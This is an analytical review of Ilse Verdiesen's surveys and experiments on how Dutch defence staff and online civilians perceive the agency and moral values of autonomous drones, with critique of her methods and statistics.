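# Ilse Verdiesen's surveys on how soldiers and civilians see autonomous weapons

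## What Verdiesen set out to learn, and how the surveys were designed

Ilse Verdiesen is a Dutch army officer and a researcher at Delft University of Technology. In 2017 she ran some of the first experiments on how people see autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets on their own once someone has deployed them. She did the work during a five-month army posting to the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She joined the research group that created the Moral Machine, a website where about three million people had judged whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash.

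Verdiesen's question came out of a political dispute. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, holds that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". For her master's thesis, she looked for evidence for this claim. In *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, Verdiesen (2017) reported that she had found no empirical research on the values involved, and very little on how soldiers or the general public see the weapons. She considered a 2015 online poll too limited to support firm conclusions. Psychologists had documented exhaustion, burnout and post-traumatic stress among remote operators of armed drones, but she found no one who had extended that research to drones that choose their own targets. In *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum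 (2019) knew of two more surveys, one American and one worldwide, but still of no study of the moral values. The legal question is also unresolved. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that UN talks in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that the 128 countries involved will go on talking until 2028.

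To address this gap, Verdiesen asked how soldiers and civilians perceive autonomous weapons, and which moral values matter to them when armed forces deploy such weapons in the near future. She studied perception by asking how much agency (the capacity to think, set goals, choose and plan) people ascribe to a drone. Her original subject was values, but over the first months the focus shifted to agency because it interested the MIT group. She admits that she analysed the values less thoroughly than she would have liked.

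She also limited her research to the "near future", meaning within five years, so the surveys concern drones of a kind manufacturers were already developing. She took the laws of war as given. Armed forces divide an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), and she studied only "target" and "engage", which involve many of the ethical decisions.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

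Governments and scholars have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, and some experts advise against having one. Kuptel and Williams, writing for NATO in 2014, objected that no machine can be autonomous in the literal sense. Verdiesen reviewed the competing definitions and adopted that of two Dutch government advisory councils. Under their definition, a person decides to deploy the weapon, knowing that nobody can stop the attack after launch. The weapon then selects and attacks targets that match preset criteria, without human intervention. Verdiesen preferred this definition because it mentions the criteria and because it ties the weapon to the military targeting process, in which a person has to make a decision before launch.

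Verdiesen gave her respondents a shorter description, in which an autonomous drone was a weapon that, after launch, picks and attacks its targets with no further human involvement. She left out the preset criteria and the warning that nobody can call the attack off. A respondent could easily have pictured a less constrained weapon than the one the councils had in mind, and would then have answered about that weapon.

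### Value-sensitive design, and where she departed from it

Verdiesen organised the project around value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology. It has three phases, and designers move back and forth between them. In the conceptual phase they work out who has a stake in the technology, including both its users and the other people it will affect, and they identify and define the values at issue. In the empirical phase they study how those people understand and experience the technology in its setting. In the technical phase they examine the features of the technology itself.

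For her conceptual phase, Verdiesen reviewed the literature on weapons, values and agency. She skipped the full stakeholder analysis and chose two groups, military personnel and the general public, because these were the respondents available to her. She did not set out to recruit people who live where such drones would operate, though they count as stakeholders under the method's own definition because the technology affects them most.

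Verdiesen spent most of her time on the empirical phase, partly to answer critics of value-sensitive design, who complain that it treats certain values as universal when they may vary with culture and context. Asking people is a sensible response, but her surveys answer the criticism only in part. Verdiesen and colleagues concede that their samples came from north-western Europe and the United States and that the study takes a Western view.

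In the technical phase, she drew up a proposal for a Moral Machine about autonomous weapons, since designing a weapon was far beyond the scope of a master's thesis. She later attributed these departures from the method to having used it to structure a research project, when it is meant to guide the design of an artefact.

### From questionnaire to experiment

The data came in six rounds. Three of them used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

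| Round | Who took part | Usable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Value questionnaire (March–April 2017) | People reached through social media, a recruitment site and MIT | 57 of 69 |
| Expert interviews | Specialists in AI, autonomous weapons and military operations | 6 |
| Pilot 1 | Mechanical Turk workers | 510 |
| Pilot 2 | Mechanical Turk workers | 709 |
| Study 1 (June 2017) | Staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence | 239 of 327 |
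| Study 2 (after the thesis) | Mechanical Turk workers | 294 |

The questionnaire took about five minutes. It asked people to rank four values from medical ethics by how well they apply to autonomous weapons, to pick five more from a list of sixteen, and to name at least one value missing from both lists.

Verdiesen asked each of the six experts to choose three photographs before the interview and then explain what value each one stood for. The experts were Toby Walsh, an AI researcher; Peter Asaro of the New School, who also spoke for the campaign against the weapons; Miriam Struyk of the Dutch peace organisation PAX; Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania; and two Dutch staff officers. Verdiesen and a fellow student coded the transcripts separately and kept the values on which their codings agreed. These two rounds and the literature supplied the values that the experiments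 later tested.

The pilots were already experiments, in which each respondent read one version of a short story about a drone strike and then answered questions. Pilot 1 had ten versions, which differed in the kind of drone, how much independent judgment the drone or its operator had, and whether bystanders died. Pilot 2 had fourteen. Some of these described a drone that had learned from an earlier mission, had trained on hundreds of thousands of similar situations, or behaved somewhat unpredictably. Verdiesen was looking for algorithm aversion, the tendency to punish a machine's mistake more harshly than a person's, but she ran out of time to pursue it.

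Verdiesen also used the pilots to decide how many responses to collect next. She calculated that about 200 would be enough for three versions of the story, assuming an effect size of 0.4, an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. That looks optimistic, because if 0.4 is the standardised difference between two averages, the textbook formula gives about 98 people per version, and no version in Study 1 had that many. So where Study 1 found no significant difference between two versions, there may still be a modest one.

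### The convoy story

Studies 1 and 2 used the same story. A military convoy is carrying supplies to a camp near Mosul, Iraq, and the commander has ordered an armed drone to support it. Three miles from the camp, a vehicle behind a mountain range approaches the convoy at high speed. Four people inside have large weapon-shaped objects, and the driver is a known member of an insurgent group. The drone attacks, killing all four passengers and five children who were playing near the road.

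The story has three versions:

- **Human-operated version.** The introduction explains that a human being controls the drone remotely. In the story the human operator detects the vehicle, sees the four people and identifies the driver. The sentence about the attack, however, has "the human operated drone" as its subject.
- **Neutral version.** The introduction gives the short definition of an autonomous weapon. The autonomous drone does the detecting and identifying as well as the attacking, and the text offers no account of how it reaches its decision.
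- **High-agency version.** This repeats the neutral version and adds one clause before the attack: the drone "independently deliberates between a series of options", compares their advantages and drawbacks, and then chooses to strike.

Verdiesen deliberately kept the changes this small so that she could trace any difference in the answers to them. This works well for the two autonomous versions, which differ by a single clause. The human-operated version differs from the neutral one in more than the drone's label, because a person now does the looking and recognising. That is hard to avoid in a story about remote control, but it means the comparison tests a whole change of roles.

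The pilot studies included versions in which only the four passengers died. Verdiesen dropped these from the later studies because she had room for only three versions and the differences between weapons showed most clearly when the children were killed. Every respondent in Studies 1 and 2 therefore judged a strike that had killed children, and the text leaves open whether anyone, human or machine, could have seen them in time. Their answers may be a poor guide to what they would think of a drone that hit only its target.

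After reading the story, respondents answered four questions about agency and nine about values on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). All of the questions were about the drone, even in the human-operated version. Pilot 2 had asked about the operator, but for Study 1 Verdiesen wanted to compare the machines. At one point she also told respondents to select 40, and she excluded anyone whose answer fell outside 38 to 42. Before Study 1 she registered her prediction about agency on the Open Science Framework, a public archive that time-stamps research plans, and marked the analysis of the values as exploratory.

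### Who answered

Neither MIT nor the ministry allowed Verdiesen to collect personal information such as email or IP addresses, so she sent an anonymous link to about 40 military colleagues, who passed it on, and posted a news item on the army's internal website. Study 1 ran for 16 days and received 327 responses. After she removed the incomplete ones and those that failed the attention check, 239 remained, 227 of them from men.

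This Ministry of Defence sample consists of 149 military personnel and 90 civilian employees. Verdiesen kept the civilians in because she thought 149 people were too few for a robust analysis. In the abstract of the 2019 article, Verdiesen and colleagues call it a sample of military personnel, but they give the correct breakdown later in the article.

Verdiesen describes other problems with the anonymous link. Someone could take the survey twice, discuss it with a colleague who had yet to take it, or forward it to a person outside the ministry, and she had no way to check. The uneven split between the three versions is more troubling. The software should have divided people evenly, but 64 usable responses came from the human-operated version and 96 from the neutral one, which leaves 79 for the high-agency version. The software may have been at fault, or people who had expected a survey on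 autonomous weapons may have given up when they saw that it described an ordinary drone. If people did give up for that reason, those who stayed may differ from one version to another, and random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Verdiesen was still asking the survey company about the cause when she finished the thesis. The 2019 article gives the same range of 64 to 96 responses per version and does not discuss the cause.

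For Study 2 the researchers went back to Mechanical Turk and collected 294 valid responses, 168 of them from men. Each version of the story received between 91 and 110 responses, a much more even split than in Study 1. Verdiesen's thesis had instead recommended repeating the experiment with a representative sample of Dutch civilians. Workers on Mechanical Turk live mostly in the United States, and she had warned that they might not represent even the American population. The samples in the two studies therefore differ in nationality and in the share of men as well as in occupation, so these data cannot show whether military service explains any disagreement between them. Verdiesen and colleagues report the two studies separately and accept that they cannot compare them directly.

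### Where the results appeared

Verdiesen's thesis of August 2017 contains the questionnaire, the interviews, both pilots and Study 1, including everything on agency. Study 2 came too late to be included. Verdiesen wrote the 2019 article with two of her supervisors, the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio and the AI researcher Virginia Dignum. It covers the values in Studies 1 and 2 but leaves out the agency scores.

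In between, Verdiesen wrote a two-page student paper, *The Design of Human Oversight in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), for the 2018 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New Orleans. It summarises her proposal for a Moral Machine and sets out a plan for a doctorate on how people can keep oversight of autonomous weapons, so that someone can be held to account for what the weapons do. It reports no survey results. The version she had submitted to the student programme, *The design of human oversight in Autonomous Weapons* (2018), describes the aims of the thesis at more length, also without findings.

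EuroISME, a European society for military ethics, chose the thesis as its thesis of the year 2018 and published it as Verdiesen's *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (2020), with her rank of major on the title page. The academic publisher Brill then published a book edition, Verdiesen's *Agency Perception and Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which adds French and German translations. Jeroen van den Hoven, a Delft professor of ethics and the philosophy of technology, chaired the thesis committee. He is not an author of the 2019 article, which acknowledges his comments and supervision.

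## How much agency people ascribed to the weapon

### Building the score

Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers mean different things by "agency", so Verdiesen began with how each field describes it. Psychologists found in 2007 that people judge minds on two dimensions, experience, which includes hunger, fear and pain, and agency, which includes self-control, planning and thought. AI researchers describe software agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The philosopher Kenneth Himma holds that a moral agent must choose freely after deliberation and must understand concepts such as right and wrong.

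Verdiesen listed the traits in seven such works, grouped those she judged similar and counted how often each group came up. She turned each of the five groups that came up more than once into a statement about the drone for respondents to rate.

| Trait | Times it came up | Statement, in substance |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | 5 | The drone thinks independently about the vehicle and deliberates between options |
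| Goal setting | 4 | The drone decides independently whether eliminating the vehicle should be its goal |
| Achieving goals | 4 | The drone decides independently whether to carry out a plan: pick the target, calibrate its weapons, attack |
| Moral rules | 3 | The drone independently consults the commander's moral rules and decides whether the strike is appropriate |
| Acting freely | 2 | The drone has several options and decides independently whether it needs to eliminate the vehicle |

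Verdiesen left out nine other traits that came up only once, including memory, responsibility and "autonomous". Counting was the most objective method she could think of, but grouping the traits still took judgment. For instance, she classed "beliefs" as thought and split "intentions" between setting goals and achieving them. She accepts that she may have missed relevant traits and that other researchers would find the selection hard to reproduce. She also never tested whether the statements were the right ones.

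Averaging several answers into one score makes sense only if the answers move together. To check this she used Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people respond to a set of questions. For *k* questions the formula is:

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the separate questions ÷ variance of their total)

If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. The more the answers rise and fall together, the closer alpha comes to 1. Verdiesen required an alpha of at least 0.7.

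In pilot 1, alpha for the five questions was about .9, and only removing the moral-rules question raised it. That question also stood apart from the others in a principal component analysis, a method for finding the few underlying dimensions that account for most of the variation, and Verdiesen dropped it. Alpha for the remaining four questions was .933 in pilot 1, .914 in pilot 2 and .865 in Study 1. If the four questions have a similar spread, the average correlation between pairs was about .78, .73 and .62 respectively.

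These figures are high, but they show only that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, not that the statements measure agency. Four paraphrases of one statement would also produce a high alpha, and these four are close to paraphrases, since the drone does something "independently" in all of them and "decides" in three. Dropping the moral-rules question made the score more consistent but removed the only question about morality, so a high score does not mean that someone saw the drone as a moral agent in Himma's sense.

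### The two pilots

Pilot 1 had low-agency, neutral and high-agency versions of the story about the autonomous drone. In the low-agency version, the commander had programmed the drone to attack vehicles like the one in the story. In the high-agency version, the commander had not done this, and the drone weighed its options and decided for itself. The neutral version mentioned neither programming nor deliberation. Two other versions had a human operator who either followed orders or made the decision alone.

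Respondents gave all the autonomous drones much higher agency scores than the human-operated one. They also scored the high-agency drone above the low-agency one (p < .001). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions had no effect. The neutral and low-agency drones did not differ significantly (p = .209). The human-operated drone's score did not differ significantly between versions where its operator had orders and versions where the operator acted alone (p = .125). Bystander deaths changed the scores by only two or three points out of 100, so the agency scores in Study 1, where bystanders died in every version, probably do not depend on that outcome.

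In pilot 2, Verdiesen asked people who had read the human-operated version about the operator instead of the drone. Their scores were now at the same level as those for the high-agency weapons. Only the low-agency drone's scores differed significantly from the rest. The added details about learning, training and unpredictability made almost no difference.

Comparisons between human-operated and autonomous weapons give quite different results depending on whom or what the questions are about. In pilot 1, people had just read that a human operator spotted the vehicle, recognised the driver and attacked. They then rated whether *the drone* decided independently, so a low rating was the correct answer.

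Pilot 2 is also a check on the score itself. The human operator scored no higher than a high-agency drone, though nobody doubts that a human operator has a mind. One explanation is that the four questions measure who made the decision in the story, so any decision-maker can score highly, even one without a mind. A less likely one is that people think such a drone has as much of a mind as a person.

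### The prediction and the result

Verdiesen expected soldiers to regard an autonomous weapon like any other weapon, as a tool for achieving an effect. She registered the hypothesis that military personnel "will not perceive Autonomous Weapons as possessing mental states". At least one respondent took this view, commenting that a drone is "a mere instrument".

Verdiesen predicted from the hypothesis that readers of the neutral version would give the drone about the same agency score as readers of the human-operated version, and a clearly lower score than readers of the high-agency version. The Mechanical Turk workers in pilot 1 had scored the neutral drone far above the human-operated one, so she was in effect predicting that Dutch defence staff would score it differently.

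They did not. The table gives Verdiesen's reported p-values. The last column is a rough estimate of the size of each difference, calculated from the p-value and the group sizes.

| Versions compared | p | Approximate difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Human-operated and neutral | .001 | 0.54 |
| Human-operated and high-agency | below .001 | 0.6 or more |
| Neutral and high-agency | .063 | 0.28 |

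The neutral drone scored well above the human-operated drone and only slightly below the high-agency one. Verdiesen therefore rejected her hypothesis and concluded that military and civilian staff at the ministry see autonomous weapons as having "agentic properties" and as more than tools.

The difference between the human-operated and neutral versions is clear, and it would remain significant at a stricter threshold that accounts for the three tests. The comparison between the neutral and high-agency versions is inconclusive. A p-value of .063 does not show that the two drones scored the same, particularly with groups this small, so her second prediction may still be right.

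The hypothesis was about military personnel, but the sample also included the ministry's civilian employees. This probably matters little for the main comparison, because the two groups gave similar scores in both the human-operated and the neutral version. In the high-agency version, however, military respondents ascribed much more agency to the weapon than civilians did, and the difference was significant.

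Verdiesen had not predicted this gap and treats it as tentative. Only 79 people read the high-agency version, so the gap is based on a few dozen answers from each group. She suggests two explanations but calls both speculative. The share of people who had worked with AI was 10 per cent higher among the civilians, though the groups were otherwise very similar, and soldiers may have taken the description literally while civilians interpreted it more freely.

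If the gap between soldiers and civilians is real, though, her second prediction may have held for soldiers, the group it was about. Both groups scored the neutral drone alike, but soldiers scored the high-agency drone higher, so the difference between the two drones must have been larger among soldiers than in the whole sample.

### The uneven groups

These comparisons depend on the readers of the three versions having been alike to begin with. The uneven split between the versions (64, 96 and 79 responses) casts doubt on that. A chi-square test, which measures how far counts differ from those expected, gives about 6.4 with two degrees of freedom if the expected groups are equal. Chance alone would produce an imbalance this large about 4 per cent of the time. The imbalance is more suspicious because the software was supposed to balance the groups instead of leaving them to chance.

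Selective dropout is the more damaging of Verdiesen's two explanations. If people quit because they were disappointed to encounter an ordinary drone, this would bias the comparison that led her to reject the hypothesis. She considers the other explanation, a software fault, harmless, which is true if the fault was unrelated to who was answering. But the link spread from colleague to colleague, so a fault that sent most of the early respondents to one version could still have made the groups differ.

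A rough calculation suggests that disappointed readers cannot be the whole explanation. If the software divided all 327 respondents evenly, with 109 to each version, then the human-operated version lost 45 people through incomplete answers or failed attention checks, the high-agency version 30 and the neutral version 13. Disappointment might explain the 45, but it does not explain why the high-agency version lost more than twice as many people as the neutral one, since both opened with the same description of an autonomous drone. These figures are only illustrative, because some of the 327 may have left before they saw any story. A count of how many people opened each version would settle the question.

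Even if selective dropout occurred, it probably did not create the main result. The human-operated version had 32 fewer usable responses than the neutral one. If 32 more people had stayed and scored the human-operated drone as highly as readers of the neutral version scored theirs, the difference would have shrunk by a third, to about 0.36 standard deviations, and would still have been significant. To remove the difference, those 32 people would have had to score the human-operated drone about one standard deviation above the neutral drone's average. Pilot 1, which had 49 to 54 people in every version, also found a large difference in the same direction.

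### Whether the score shows belief in mental states

The wording of the questions is a more serious problem than the group sizes. Readers of either autonomous version saw the short definition, which rules out human involvement after launch, before they rated four statements in which the drone acts "independently". Someone who thinks of the drone as a mere machine could agree with much of this, just as they might say a thermostat decides when to turn on the heating. Readers of the human-operated version had learned that a person controls the drone, which made the same statements plainly false. The definitions alone would produce a difference between the versions, whatever readers believed about minds. Verdiesen had left "autonomous" off her list of traits because it came up only once, but every question included the idea through the word "independently".

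The story and the survey questions overlap even more in the high-agency version, where the drone deliberates "between a series of options" and the question about thought uses the same phrase. A high rating on that question may show only that the respondent read the story carefully. This would fit Verdiesen's suggestion that soldiers took the description literally.

Verdiesen's test also does not match her hypothesis, which was about whether people believe that a weapon has mental states at all. She compared the versions with one another, and two groups can differ significantly even when both mostly disagree with the statements. She describes the human-operated drone's score as low and the high-agency drone's as high, but she set no level at which a score would count as belief in a mind. From these results and the earlier literature, she suggests as a first piece of common ground that soldiers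 and civilians both think autonomous weapons deliberate and make plans, but the data do not support so strong a claim.

Verdiesen has a case, because readers of the neutral version gave almost as high a score as people who had read that the drone deliberates. She wrote that version to draw out the ideas people already had about autonomous weapons. If its readers had only been applying the definition, they should have agreed that the drone decides independently but been less willing to agree that it thinks and deliberates. The averaged score doesn't show whether they made that distinction. Neither does the high alpha, because answers to two questions can rise and fall together even when one gets much lower ratings. The average for each question would be more informative.

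She also points to earlier research in which people attributed minds to computers and perceived robots as agents. *Hazardous machinery*, a later paper by Dawtry and Callan (2023), offers some support. They found that people ascribed more agency to a sophisticated military robot involved in a civilian's death than to a less sophisticated one, and concluded that people spontaneously understand a robot's autonomy as something like human agency. Verdiesen's respondents may have done the same with the drone.

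But people can see agency in a machine without thinking it has a full mind. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray report nine studies in which people objected to machines making moral decisions, including military ones, partly because they thought machines lack a complete mind. Verdiesen's respondents could have held that view and still agreed that the drone decided independently to attack. To distinguish perceived agency from perceived mind, she would have needed to ask what the drone believes, wants or understands, and to have respondents rate a human operator on the same questions.

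## Which values divided the two kinds of drone, and whether the groups agreed

After the agency questions, respondents rated the same drone on nine measures: blame, trust, harm, human dignity, confidence, expectations, support, fairness and anxiety. Verdiesen and colleagues conclude that military and civilian respondents have common ground on two of them, human dignity and anxiety. Common ground on dignity would be important because opponents of autonomous weapons often appeal to it, and one might expect soldiers to find that argument less persuasive than civilians do.

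### How Verdiesen chose the nine measures

Verdiesen started from nine works on the ethics of weapons and listed the values that more than one mentioned: human dignity, harm, security, responsibility and accountability. The 57 people who completed her value questionnaire gave similar answers. Among the four values from medical ethics, they ranked non-maleficence (not intentionally putting others at risk of harm) first, followed by beneficence, justice and autonomy. From a list of sixteen values, they most often picked security, intelligence, responsibility, justice and social order. When they had to name a value of their own, they most often named accountability and effectiveness.

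These answers are hard to interpret because the questionnaire asked which values "apply most to Autonomous Weapons". Someone could choose security because the weapons protect it or because they threaten it. Someone who chose intelligence may just have been describing a weapon that runs on AI.

Verdiesen and her fellow coder agreed on 22 values in the six expert interviews. Both found control in four interviews and accountability in two. They agreed on responsibility, harm and human dignity in only one interview each, though another expert spoke of a right to be killed by a person, which is close to dignity. They agreed on fairness in none. Yet Verdiesen writes that she chose fairness, harm, human dignity and responsibility for pilot 1 because the experts had mentioned them most. One expert returned to dignity several times, but the experts returned to control far more often.

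Some of the final nine measures clearly link to this groundwork. Harm corresponds to non-maleficence and fairness to justice, and Verdiesen used blame to study responsibility. But the nine leave out security, accountability and control. They also include trust, confidence, expectations, support and anxiety, which are in neither the questionnaire results nor the agreed interview codes. The researchers included anxiety because they were curious how a future weapon would compare with a present one.

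Verdiesen acknowledges that three researchers debated at length which values to include and finally relied on rules of thumb. She gives the inclusion of harm but not control as an example, and thinks that other researchers would probably have chosen differently. In the 2019 article, Verdiesen and colleagues justify the choice more confidently, explaining that these nine values came up most often in the literature and that respondents considered them the most important. For most of the nine, the results in the thesis do not support that explanation.

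### What the questions measured

Respondents rated the statement "The actions of the drone respect human dignity" for human dignity, "The drone is to blame for the action" for blame, and "The actions of the drone worry me" for anxiety.

Verdiesen defines values as what people consider important in life, and she set out to learn which values matter to people. But with these statements, respondents rated how well a drone does on a value that the researchers had already picked. Someone who cares deeply about dignity and someone who hardly thinks about it could both answer 30. The experiments can therefore show that one drone scores lower on dignity than another, but not that dignity matters more to people than, say, security. Only the questionnaire with 57 respondents came close to measuring which values matter to people.

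The nine measures also overlap. The statements for trust and confidence are both about whether the drone will act correctly in the future, so similar results on the two amount to one finding. The harm statement is about whether the drone's actions caused harm. Five children died in every version, so respondents had little reason to answer it differently from one version to another.

### The results

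Verdiesen and colleagues chart the average answers for four of the measures.

| Measure | Sample | Human-operated | Neutral | High-agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Ministry of Defence | 36 | 28 | 24 |
| Human dignity | Online civilians | 29 | 31 | 31 |
| Anxiety | Ministry of Defence | 53 | 67 | 72 |
| Anxiety | Online civilians | 58 | 66 | 70 |
| Trust | Ministry of Defence | 41 | 30 | 30 |
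| Trust | Online civilians | 43 | 40 | 42 |
| Blame | Ministry of Defence | 23 | 15 | 18 |
| Blame | Online civilians | 29 | about 50 | about 50 |

The Ministry of Defence sample also had more confidence in the human-operated drone than in the autonomous one, and supported its use more. The two drones scored about the same on harm, fairness and expectations, though Verdiesen had expected the human-operated drone to seem fairer. She suggests that people may trust human-operated drones more because they are familiar with them, or because they trust people more than autonomous systems, but she could not tell which.

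Civilians in the online sample distinguished less between the drones, rating them similarly on dignity, trust, confidence, expectations, harm and fairness. But they worried more about the autonomous drones, blamed them much more and supported them less, especially in the high-agency version.

People rated neither kind of drone highly. Even the human-operated one scored only 36 and 29 on dignity, and on average people agreed that it worried them. The children's deaths probably explain much of this. In pilot 1, support dropped sharply when bystanders died, but it differed only slightly, and not significantly, between human-operated and autonomous drones.

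### What the charts can show

Each bar in the charts has a line extending one standard error above and below the average. The standard error measures how much an average would vary from sample to sample. Verdiesen treats two averages as not significantly different if these lines overlap, which is correct for lines of this length. But averages whose lines don't overlap may not be significantly different either.

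Suppose two averages have the same standard error, *s*. If their lines just touch, the averages are 2*s* apart. The standard error of the difference between them is √(*s*² + *s*²), or about 1.41*s*, so:

2*s* ÷ 1.41*s* ≈ 1.41, which gives p ≈ .16

That is well short of statistical significance. For p to reach .05, the averages must be about 2.8*s* apart, which leaves a gap of roughly 0.8*s* between the ends of the lines.

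For Study 1, Verdiesen reports significant differences between the human-operated drone and the autonomous weapons on trust, dignity, confidence, support and anxiety. She gives no exact p-values and describes reading the lines and running a t-test (a standard test for comparing two averages) as two ways to get the same result, so it is unclear by how much each difference passed the test for significance.

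The dignity result for the neutral version is the most doubtful. With groups of 64 and 96, an 8-point difference is significant only if the standard deviation (the typical spread of the answers) is about 25 points or less. If it is 30, p is about .10, but the 12-point difference for the high-agency version would still be significant, as would the differences on trust and anxiety. Nine measures and three versions also allow 27 comparisons, of which one or two would pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance alone. The uneven groups in Study 1 add to the doubt.

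Verdiesen and colleagues give no significance tests for Study 2. Roughly, with about 98 people per version and a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, a difference has to be at least 7 to 8.4 points to be significant. On anxiety, the 12-point difference in the high-agency version is large enough, while the 8-point difference in the neutral version is borderline. The difference on blame is about 20 points, which would give a p-value below .01 even with the widest possible spread, where every respondent chose either 0 or 100.

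### A correlation with the wrong sign

In her thesis, Verdiesen analysed only seven of the nine measures for Study 1, leaving out blame and harm because neither correlated significantly with the agency score. This was a poor reason to drop them, because answers can differ between versions without following the agency score. The blame results, which complicate the claim of common ground, appeared only in the 2019 article.

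Verdiesen found a negative correlation between the agency score and unease in both pilot 2 (−.076) and Study 1, where it was stronger. As she explains in her methods chapter, a negative correlation means that one measure tends to fall as the other rises, yet she concludes both times that people felt more anxious when they perceived more agency.

Reverse scoring could explain the pilot result. If a high answer meant feeling at ease, Verdiesen's interpretation would be right, but she does not print the pilot's wording. In Study 1, a high answer meant more worry, so her interpretation is right only if she reversed the scores before calculating the correlation.

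The negative correlation could also be real. Agency scores and worry were both higher for the autonomous weapons than for the human-operated drone, which by itself would produce a positive correlation. A negative correlation would therefore require that people who read the same version worried less the more agency they saw. This is possible because a drone that weighs its options may seem less likely to make a mistake. Until someone checks the data, the correlation is not evidence that perceived agency makes people anxious.

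### Who was to blame

The blame statement names the drone even in the version where a person controls it. A respondent who blamed the operator might therefore give a low answer, because the drone was only a tool, or a high one, because the text describes the attacker as "the human operated drone".

The online civilians blamed the human-operated drone less (29) than the autonomous weapons (about 50), as one would expect if they saw the drone as a tool and blamed its operator. The Ministry of Defence sample blamed the human-operated drone slightly more (23) than the autonomous weapons (15 and 18), which surprised Verdiesen and colleagues. Perhaps ministry staff counted the operator as part of the drone. They may also believe that a machine cannot be to blame for anything, since their averages for the autonomous weapons are close to outright rejection. Or the differences may be due to chance,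 as the researchers published no test of them.

Neither study included a question about human responsibility, though Verdiesen and colleagues believe their results support the view that autonomous weapons affect it.

The pilot surveys included questions about blame. In pilot 1, respondents put more blame on the commander when the drone had low agency, and more on the drone when it had deliberated. Higher agency scores went with more blame for the drone (r = .183) and less for the commander (r = −.239). Blame seems to shift from person to machine, but only weakly, since these correlations account for only about 3 and 6 per cent of the variation.

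The pilot story also made this result likely, since the commander had programmed only the low-agency drone to attack, and respondents may have blamed the commander for that. Pilot 2 is more interesting because people blamed the commander much less when the drone that killed the children could learn or was somewhat unpredictable. Verdiesen thought they might have shifted the blame to the drone.

Verdiesen dropped the questions about the commander before Study 1 because she was unsure what was going on and thought the subject needed more reading and more pilot studies. This was a loss, because whether a person remains accountable is one of the main disputes about autonomous weapons.

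### Whether there is common ground

The online civilians rated autonomous weapons and human-operated drones about the same on respect for human dignity. The autonomous weapons scored 2 points higher, which is too small a difference to mean anything. Yet Verdiesen and colleagues write in the abstract that both groups see less respect for human dignity in autonomous weapons. Later in the article they describe the civilians' ratings as equal, and in the discussion they call the effect "less apparent" in Study 2, though it would be more accurate to say that they did not find it.

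Study 2 could have missed a small effect. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 10-point advantage for the autonomous weapons to a 6-point advantage for the human-operated drone. This is consistent with a smaller version of the ministry result, but not with an advantage of 8 or 12 points for the human-operated drone.

Verdiesen first claimed that the military and the public shared common ground on dignity and anxiety in her thesis, before she had civilian data. Her evidence was the Ministry of Defence sample and interviews with experts, whose views she treated as those of the general public. Study 2 later supported the claim for anxiety but not for dignity, but the researchers continued to claim common ground on both. EuroISME, in its description of the book edition, also presents common ground between "military and societal groups" on both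 values as clear.

The published results also do not show what soldiers think. More than a third of the Ministry of Defence sample were civilian employees, and Verdiesen reports separate results for the two groups only on agency. If the soldiers and their civilian colleagues disagreed about dignity, the combined averages would not show it.

Pilot 2 offers better evidence that civilians care about dignity here. Its respondents, also Mechanical Turk workers, thought the human operator acted with much more respect for human dignity than every autonomous drone except the one that had trained on hundreds of thousands of similar situations. But respondents rated the operator in pilot 2 and the drone in Study 2. Civilians may well believe that a human attacker shows more respect for dignity than a machine does, and still see no difference between two machines.

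Verdiesen uses Study 1 to dispute Kasher's 2016 argument that respect for dignity depends on the intentions and decisions of the person operating a weapon, not on the nature of the weapon. She says the intentions and decisions were the same in all her versions, so the nature of the weapon must matter to people. But a person controlled the drone in only one version, so the intentions and decisions were not the same. The ministry staff may have rated that drone higher because a person was making the decisions, as Kasher's view would predict.

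Both samples were more anxious about the autonomous weapons, though Verdiesen and colleagues concede that anxiety is an emotion and not a moral value. Both were also less willing to support the military's use of autonomous weapons. The researchers do not include this in their common ground, although it bears most directly on policy. These results don't show that soldiers and civilians object for the same moral reasons. Verdiesen warns that the ministry's dignity ratings do not mean that military personnel disapprove of autonomous weapons or accept the experts' arguments against them.

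The researchers' main defence is that the work was exploratory. They never tested whether their questions measured the values properly, and they had already ruled out comparing the two samples directly. This is a good reason not to give much weight to gaps such as the one between 15 and 50 on blame, but the claim about dignity still fails on the civilian results alone.

They also want others to repeat the work in cultures with different attitudes to drones, robots and AI, because both samples were Western. Verdiesen thought people in the Middle East and Asia would most likely see autonomous weapons differently, and that Western views dominated the debate.

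## Follow-up studies by Verdiesen and by others

### The proposed Moral Machine

Verdiesen thought her samples were too small and too specialised to generalise from, so she designed a much larger experiment, a Moral Machine for autonomous weapons. Visitors to a website would see two drawings of a drone supporting a convoy and choose the one they found morally more acceptable. She specified six variables for the experiment.

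| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Weapon | Human-operated drone or autonomous drone |
| Location | Desert or village |
| Type of bystander | Man, woman or child |
| Number of bystanders | One to five |
| Outcome | Bystanders harmed or unharmed |
| Mission | Defend the convoy against direct threats only, or attack any vehicle on a target list |

These values combine into 240 scenes. The two scenes in a pair would differ in only one variable, which leaves 1,200 possible pairs. The design would have corrected one weakness of Studies 1 and 2, in which children died in every version. But it would have shown only which of two scenes people preferred. A visitor who found both unacceptable would still have had to pick one, and some pairs, such as one dead bystander against five, have an obvious answer.

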